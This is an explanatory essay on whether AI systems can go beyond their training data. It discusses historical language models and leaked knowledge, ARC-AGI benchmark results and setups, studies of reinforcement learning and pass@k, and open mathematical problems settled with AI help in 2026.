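In its most impressive answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This is close to the first half of Einstein's idea, but the reported answer doesn't link a pulse's energy to the light's frequency. That link explained the experiments and let physicists test the theory. The idea that light comes in pieces was also not new. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and books from before 1900 often discuss his theory.

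For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating box, but it still mostly failed. Science and Technology Daily describes the model as producing plausible language about physics, usually by imitating old texts, without grasping how the phenomena were related.

The version described on Hla's page has a physics score of 0.58, and Hla says a later version, the eleventh, is the best. The page doesn't explain the scale, so the score is mainly useful for comparing versions. It is also probably slightly inflated, because Hla saved the model at the point in training where it scored highest.

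Hla also released a related model, *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data includes Max Planck's early work on quanta and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but nothing on special relativity or photons. Giving both models the same prompts would help show how much a model gains from training on the work that led directly to a discovery.

### Talkie-1930 and leaked knowledge

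In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie-1930, a much larger historical model. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That is about twelve times as much text as the original GPT-1900 was trained on. The team also made a chat version, using questions and answers extracted from reference works of the period. They hoped to learn whether such a model could predict later scientific results.

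*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s and also identified who was president of the United States in 1936. One such answer could be a lucky guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already a well-known politician in 1930, but a pattern of such answers means that later knowledge has leaked into the training data.

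Leaks are hard to prevent because old documents rarely reach a developer in their original state. Catalogues give wrong dates, and libraries add stamps, notes and web addresses. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that wrote "Digitized by Google". Leaks can also occur in the later stages of training, when a modern LLM that writes the practice answers or grades the historical model's attempts can pass on modern ideas without mentioning any modern facts.

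Luo and colleagues tried to block these routes in their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They removed traces of digitisation from 54 billion tokens of text. They also built a new token vocabulary from the old text alone, because an existing one would have contained modern words. For instruction training, they accepted an answer only if its words appeared in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Modern AI still had some influence, because Claude wrote some of the questions for these answers, though people then checked them.

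To measure leakage, they collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025 and calculated how much the description of each event surprised a model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

For instance, if a model gives a 50-byte description a probability of 2^(−100), its surprise is 2 bits per byte. If a model has no knowledge from after its cutoff, its surprise should rise for later events. The historical models showed this rise, while the surprise of Llama 3.1, a modern LLM, stayed fairly level across the centuries. Luo and colleagues also asked the models what each event was and when it happened. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows knowledge of history, while a correct answer about a later event suggests a leak.

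These methods can detect widespread leakage, but they are less suited to ruling out the small leak that would matter most in an Einstein test. A few pages on relativity in a misdated physics book would barely affect the average surprise over thousands of events. Anyone claiming that a model rediscovered a theory would therefore also need to search the training text for that theory, including descriptions that don't use its modern name.

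### How to interpret a failure or a success

Historical models have so far failed to make the discoveries, but they are also weak at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice science questions from ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
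|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. The modern wording and subject matter of these questions put all the historical models at a disadvantage, but a model that struggles with school science was unlikely to invent quantum mechanics. Its failure to do so is therefore little evidence about frontier models, which are far larger. Even Qwen3-4B, the strongest model in the table, is very small by current standards.

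Frontier models have also had far more training. GPT-1900 was first trained on about a thousandth as much text as LeCun estimates is public on the internet, and Talkie-1930 on about a hundredth. Developers can't close the gap with money alone, because much less digitised text survives from before 1911. They have also improved frontier models' reasoning through reinforcement learning on huge numbers of mathematical and programming problems. Hla used reinforcement learning too, but on a small model and a narrow set of physics puzzles. Developers could in principle train a historical model on mathematics known by 1911, with a proof checker providing the reward, since the checker would reveal nothing about relativity.

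Historical models are also weak at writing their own answers, which the Einstein test requires. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Talkie-1930 did best among models with published parameters at assigning higher probability to authentic answers than to false or anachronistic ones. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not compete with commercial LLMs. Chronologic tests whether answers fit their period, not whether a model can discover anything, but its results suggest that a historical model may rate a good answer highly even if it could not write one. Researchers could therefore check whether a model trained on text up to 1900 rates Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect as more plausible than its rivals.

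A success would also be ambiguous, because the prompt might give away much of the answer even if the training data contained no leaks. Physicists in 1900 faced many puzzling observations, and part of their achievement was to recognise which ones required a new theory. If a prompt presents the photoelectric effect as a contradiction, the person who wrote it has already made that choice. Reinforcement learning can also give away the answer if the grader favours responses that resemble modern physics.

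Experimenters can also be misled by their own knowledge. Suppose one answer in 200 happens to resemble a later theory. An experimenter who asks 200 times will see about one such answer and recognise it at once, but a physicist in 1900 could not have told it from the other 199. The answer would count as a discovery only if the model selected it itself and worked out what followed from it.

Supposed discoveries that proved false would make a useful control. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, that turned out not to exist. Researchers could give a model with a training cutoff of 1900 the evidence for both N-rays and the photoelectric effect, in the same neutral wording. If it proposed revolutionary new physics for both, its success with the photoelectric effect would mean little. But if even a small model consistently told such cases apart and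 derived the right equations, with no hints and no trace of those equations in its training text, that would be strong evidence that LLMs can make the leap that Zahavy rules out.

Experiments with invented laws could test frontier models without a historical cutoff. Researchers might simulate planets under a force that weakens with distance in a way no real force does, give a frontier model the orbits, and ask it for the law. The law could not be in its training text. This would still be easier than Einstein's problem, because the search would be limited in advance to forces between bodies in ordinary space, and Einstein succeeded by giving up that description of gravity.

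## Tests on unfamiliar problems and the effect of reinforcement learning

The ARC-AGI tests also require AI systems to find rules that their training data should not contain. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first version in 2019, along with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now maintains the series.

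A puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest. Solvers need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second.

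Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one does not solve another. The Foundation scores systems on puzzles it has never published. LLMs that answer without first reasoning still did badly on the first version of the test in March 2026, while models that reason at length did much better. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent by November 2026 (ARC Prize, *Results*).

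Keeping the puzzles secret stops models from memorising them, but models can still practise on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few hidden ones would be unfamiliar. The Foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention the benchmark or any colours. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

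A result from the Foundation's 2026 competition also shows how much targeted preparation can achieve. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the best commercial score of a year earlier, though the model is too small to have much general knowledge.

### An environment with no instructions

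ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, which the Foundation calls environments. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

One environment, cd82, contains a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover both effects, work out that the rotation determines where the paint goes, and guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two into a plan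 and scored zero.

The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and resemblance to existing games. They considered two environments probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They published only 25 of the 135 environments. The hidden ones are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

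The score depends on how many moves a player needs on first contact:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 moves, an AI system that needs 20 scores 25 percent for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. A model that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores 6.7 percent overall. One that takes ten times as many moves on that level before getting stuck scores less than 0.1 percent, so a score below 1 percent does not mean that a model never completed a level.

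The Foundation's statement that humans can solve every environment is based on tests in which ten members of the public tried each one. The Foundation kept an environment only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public environments, so a score of 100 percent is well above what an average person achieves.

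### From under 1 percent to 100

At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize then studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which did no better. The models often correctly identified what a key did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game, or mistook it for one they knew, as when GPT-5.5 treated one environment as the arcade game Breakout. Finishing a level could also mislead them. In the environment ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for that belief to work. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model kept acting on its false theory until the run ended.

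These failures fit the view that LLMs match new situations to old ones. But within six months, the scores were very different. The table gives scores on hidden environments under two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and the adapted setup uses features that a developer built for its own model.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
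| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard scores for the last two models come from Faisal. Fable 5.2's standard score was 81.2 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier put it at 79 percent, a difference too small to affect the comparison. ARC Prize's list of results also includes an unlabeled figure of 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2, which is almost certainly not a standard score because it is so far above 81.2 percent.

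### What the adapted setup supplied

The adapted setup mainly gives the model a better memory. In July, the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two features it already used in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when space runs out instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

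Neither feature contains any information about the games. In comments quoted by The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers and were not developed for the test, but he objects to software that contains knowledge about the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups and labels them separately.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that memory, rather than the amount of reasoning, was the main obstacle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. The scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard setup, and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the model's own memory features.

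The adapted setup gives the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. It is also closer to the product that customers use. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed on the standard setup too, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two setups shows that it still does this imperfectly, which could matter in a job that produces far more information than a model can retain.

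With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure, even after AI could finish the games. Astra learns from little experience, but it uses a lot of computation between moves, which this measure doesn't count. Its best standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 environments, or $475 each, while ARC Prize paid testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

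### Models of the game in symbols and code

Astra's notes give some evidence of how it succeeds. It wrote down the objects in each game, their positions and the rules in a compact shorthand of its own, then planned sequences of moves in the same notation. When researchers let it run code, it built larger models. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

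This is a world model, and Astra built it during the game without any rules to read. The LLMs that Alaswad and colleagues tested had lost track of the state in the game FLUX even though they had the written rules. Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

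The environments are a poor test of that. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic and closed-ended, meaning that the same move in the same state always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal. The designers made them short enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes. Players also find out at once when they complete a level, which rarely happens in open-ended work.

### Whether practice explains the scores

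Some systems have scored highly on ARC-AGI-3 because people built them for it. The Foundation hired researchers to write software to help models play, and let them see three public environments. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one environment, but it still scored 0 on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what they had seen and used it to plan. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Their 99 percent is therefore a best-of-two score on the easier, public games, and is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones.

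A competition entry scored well on hidden games using a model that is probably much smaller than the leading systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test hypotheses in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. The system ran without internet access on a compressed open model of 176 billion parameters and scored 75.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Humans made most of those choices, so the score reflects the engineer's understanding of the test as well as the model's ability.

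General-purpose models offer a different kind of evidence, because a skill learned through practice on one kind of puzzle may not carry over to another. ARC Prize's results from autumn 2026 include several smaller models that did well on the static puzzles and almost completely failed at the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
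| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Part of the difference may come from the setup, as it did for the larger models. Even so, these figures are a reason not to treat a high ARC-AGI-2 score as a measure of general reasoning. A person who could solve 80% of those puzzles would probably score more than 2.5% on the games.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on similar games. If it practised a great deal, its score is weaker evidence of general ability, but still some evidence. The hidden environments differ from the public ones and from one another, so a model cannot succeed by recalling a solution. Practice could teach it a procedure of trying each key, recording the effect, guessing the goal and testing the guess. That procedure is useful far beyond these games, but a model that learned it only on small grids might not apply it to a laboratory instrument or a company's accounts.

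Some evidence comes from games that no one designed as a test of AI. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the model had probably read a lot about the first Slay the Spire. A better test would measure models on the day an entirely new format appears. ARC-AGI-3 did this in March, and the models failed, but its designers had chosen the format partly because it was hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the previous competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch therefore shows that people can still find a weakness in AI, but it doesn't show that AI is weak at most new tasks. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can invent new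 ideas.

### The Illusion of Thinking

An earlier dispute shows how easily a test can confuse a limit of the model with a limit of the setup. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested the reasoning models of the time on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

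2^n − 1 moves

so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero. The models also reasoned less as they approached that point, although they had room to continue. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could output, and that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also reported that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen later called the paper a joke and acknowledged errors in it, but the researchers had made a real mistake by including unsolvable puzzles.

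The reply does not explain why models were already failing at around 10 discs, where the list of 1,023 moves fits easily within their output limit. The models were probably making occasional slips in a long, repetitive task. As in LeCun's argument about long answers, an average of one wrong move in a thousand would spoil most such lists. A person working without paper would do worse, and few people would conclude that the person could not reason.

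Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues removed the collapse in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave each move of a 20-disc puzzle to a separate call to a small LLM, had several calls vote, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A simpler voting scheme illustrates why this works. A model that makes one error per thousand moves would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Taking the majority of three independent votes on each move would reduce that to about three, and with five votes the chance of any error would be roughly 1 percent.

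The researchers supplied the strategy, so their result shows reliable execution rather than discovery. A current agent can solve this puzzle without their method by writing a program of a dozen lines, much as Astra wrote programs for its maze. *The Illusion of Thinking* identified a real weakness in how the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures by hand, but this weakness did not set an upper limit on what systems built from such models could do.

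### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

The models that succeed at these tests were trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL). If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, pretraining on human text might still limit what the model can ever do. RL offers a way past that limit if it creates new abilities.

Researchers usually approach the question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

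pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With a large k, the measure shows what a model can do at all, even if it rarely succeeds.

Suppose a base model, one that has had pretraining but no RL, has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem in a set. After RL, the model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem in 85 percent of the set and can never solve the rest.

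| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 68% |
| 2 | 2% | 82% |
| 10 | 10% | 85% |
| 100 | 63% | 85% |
| 256 | 92% | 85% |

With one attempt, the trained model is 68 times better. With 189 or more, the base model is ahead, because it has some chance of solving every problem. In this example, RL made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

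*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew, sometimes within a few dozen. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning gained abilities that its base version lacked.

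This can happen because RL makes a rewarded approach more likely on other problems too. Suppose a model solves most problems with algebra and a few with a clever drawing. RL will mostly reward algebra, so the model may stop trying drawings, even on the problems that need them.

A high pass@k does not always mean that a model can solve a problem. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. But lucky guesses explain only part of the result. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the base models had usually reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

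A stronger reply is that the RL in these comparisons was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. To continue training without the model's answers becoming too uniform, they penalized it for moving too far from a reference copy, which they updated periodically. The trained model reliably solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where it was already good, longer training produced little gain or even a loss at high k, as Yue and colleagues had found.

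The NVIDIA result shows that RL can train a model to solve problems that the starting model could not solve in a practical number of attempts, but it does not prove that the starting model's chance of success was zero. A model with a one in 100,000 chance per attempt would almost always fail 256 times in a row. Over a long training run, though, it could succeed once and learn from that success, or work up from easier problems that use some of the same steps.

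Experiments with invented skills avoid some of this uncertainty, because researchers know exactly what the model has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters. They then used RL to train it on problems that applied two operations in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences that it had never practised. RL on single operations did not produce this ability, and neither did imitating correct solutions to the two-step problems. In this case, RL taught the model a general way to combine individual skills that it had learned in earlier training.

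Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled all of their models' training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. RL raised pass@128 only when the training problems were slightly harder than those the model had mastered. Easier problems made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve, and it solved too few of the much harder ones to learn from them. This result reconciles most of the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues may have measured the effect of training largely on problems the model could already solve, while the NVIDIA team may have measured the effect of training long enough for a model to build on weak initial skills.

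If so, further progress depends on a supply of problems at the right difficulty. Yang and colleagues describe methods in which one model proposes problems and another solves them, and the problems get harder as the solver improves. The problems have to remain varied and solvable. The two models can also adapt to each other, so that the solver keeps improving on the proposer's problems while its performance on independent tests stagnates or falls.

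For tasks with many steps, the distinction between improving reliability and adding a new ability matters less than the dispute suggests. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the trained model completes each with probability 0.8 and the base model with probability 0.01. The trained model finishes the task 11 percent of the time. The base model finishes about once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice is never, even though it can do every step. People using these models as agents would reasonably say that RL had created the ability to do the task.

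Discovery is different because one success can be enough. A mathematician with a proof checker could run a model a million times and keep the one proof that passed, so a model with a small chance of solving every problem may be more useful than one that reliably solves most problems but has no chance on the rest. Pass@k is useful in practice only when something can identify the successful attempt. All these studies used problems with defined answers, and a model can attempt most of them in minutes, so the results may not carry over to goals that take years to judge.

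## Discoveries by AI in mathematics and science

The experiments on reinforcement learning used problems whose answers somebody already knew. Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test of whether AI can go beyond human knowledge, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. In 2026, AI settled several famous ones:

| Month | Problem | Result | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
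| May | Unit distance conjecture | Disproved | Nine outside mathematicians |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | Disproved in three or more dimensions | Direct calculation, Isabelle and Lean |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture | Proved | Lean |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| December | Invariant subspace problem | Answered by a counterexample | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |
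| December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproved | Lean |

Lean and Isabelle are programs that check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. If the formal statement matches the original problem and the checking software works, an accepted proof is correct even if no person understands it.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point away from the edge of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. By choosing better numbers than 65 for larger grids, Erdős reached

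n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement, so that the best possible exponent approaches 1.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that staff were testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. The original proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. Any fixed positive δ refutes the conjecture because it was about the limit as n grows. The gain is small at any practical size, since n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n is about 10^71.

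*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and the seven other mathematicians in the table, gives a shorter proof and traces where its ideas came from. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many richer systems of this kind. Sawin explains that the obvious generalisation, picking one system and taking more and more of its points, only recovers Erdős's result. This happens with every system, so it gives no hint that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the range of the points fixed and moved through an endless sequence of increasingly complicated systems. The theory that guarantees a suitable sequence dates from the 1960s, and mathematicians had already used it to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

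Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample in number systems of limited complexity. Tsimerman had also considered letting the complexity grow, but found the idea daunting because such attempts are hard to follow and often fail. According to Thomas Bloom, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to doubt Erdős, have faith in more complicated number systems, and know the right part of number theory to succeed. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* likewise attributes the success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known methods. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group of suitable experts looking for a counterexample would have found one in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them.

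Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests a way to measure how difficult a proof is to find. Suppose an expert who receives a hint of k bits can reconstruct the proof in time t. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

A 10-bit hint replaces a search through about a thousand possibilities, and a 30-bit hint replaces a search through about a billion. Gowers thinks three hints would take an expert most of the way to the unit distance proof: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of growing complexity while keeping the primes small. The first two are common advice, so they need very few bits. Gowers therefore guesses that the proof needs fairly few bits of hints in total, and many fewer than the proof Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a related problem of Erdős's.

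Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would probably have required a major new idea. But he predicted that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be harder to dismiss.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns equally many, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes a tiny region around a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed locally. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map that can be reversed near every point can also be reversed as a whole. This is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial whose slope is never zero, even at complex numbers, must have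 a constant slope. Its graph is then a sloped straight line, so the polynomial never takes the same value twice.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem, and the AI model Claude Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the result the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

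A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If two points land on the same place, the map cannot be reversed. Three do so here: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, every term vanishes except z in the formula for A. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

A = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

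B = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Reversing both signs leaves A unchanged and negates B and C, which stay zero.

A reader also has to check that the determinant is never zero. It comes from a table of how fast each output changes with each input. When x = 0, the table is simple:

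| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| B | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant adds and subtracts products that use one entry from each row and each column. When x is zero, only one of these products, 1 × 1 × 2, contains no zeros, and it has a minus sign, so the determinant is −2 for all values of y and z. When x is not zero, the algebra is longer, but software can expand it almost instantly, and every term except −2 cancels.

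That cancellation makes the map very hard to find by brute force. In a typical map of this degree, the determinant has 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which would have to cancel. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (The What's new post gives 1,299 terms, which is an arithmetic error, and counts the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial.) Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map independently in Isabelle, and others checked it in Lean. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when Tao wrote.

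Mathematicians later found a reason why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and (t − 1) × (t − 2)(t − 3) is the same cubic as (t − 2) × (t − 1)(t − 3) or (t − 3) × (t − 1)(t − 2). Three different pairs of factors give the same product, much as the counterexample sends three points to the same place. But if we know roughly which root belonged to the linear factor, and fix the scale of the factors, we can recover them exactly, so we can reverse the multiplication locally. The pairs of factors form a curved four-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture is about flat space. One kind of three-dimensional slice through the curved space happens to be equivalent to flat space, though Tao has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for why.

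The ingredients are familiar to any mathematician, but nobody had combined them this way. One cannot tell from the formula alone whether Fable had this picture in mind or found the map in another way.

### Proofs of long-standing conjectures

By October 2026, AI could do more than find counterexamples. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

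AI also helped to settle questions about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with friction, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could blow up, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite after a finite time. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced in September that its internal LLM had found a blow-up in these equations when an outside force drives the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University found one without the outside force, with heavy use of AI.

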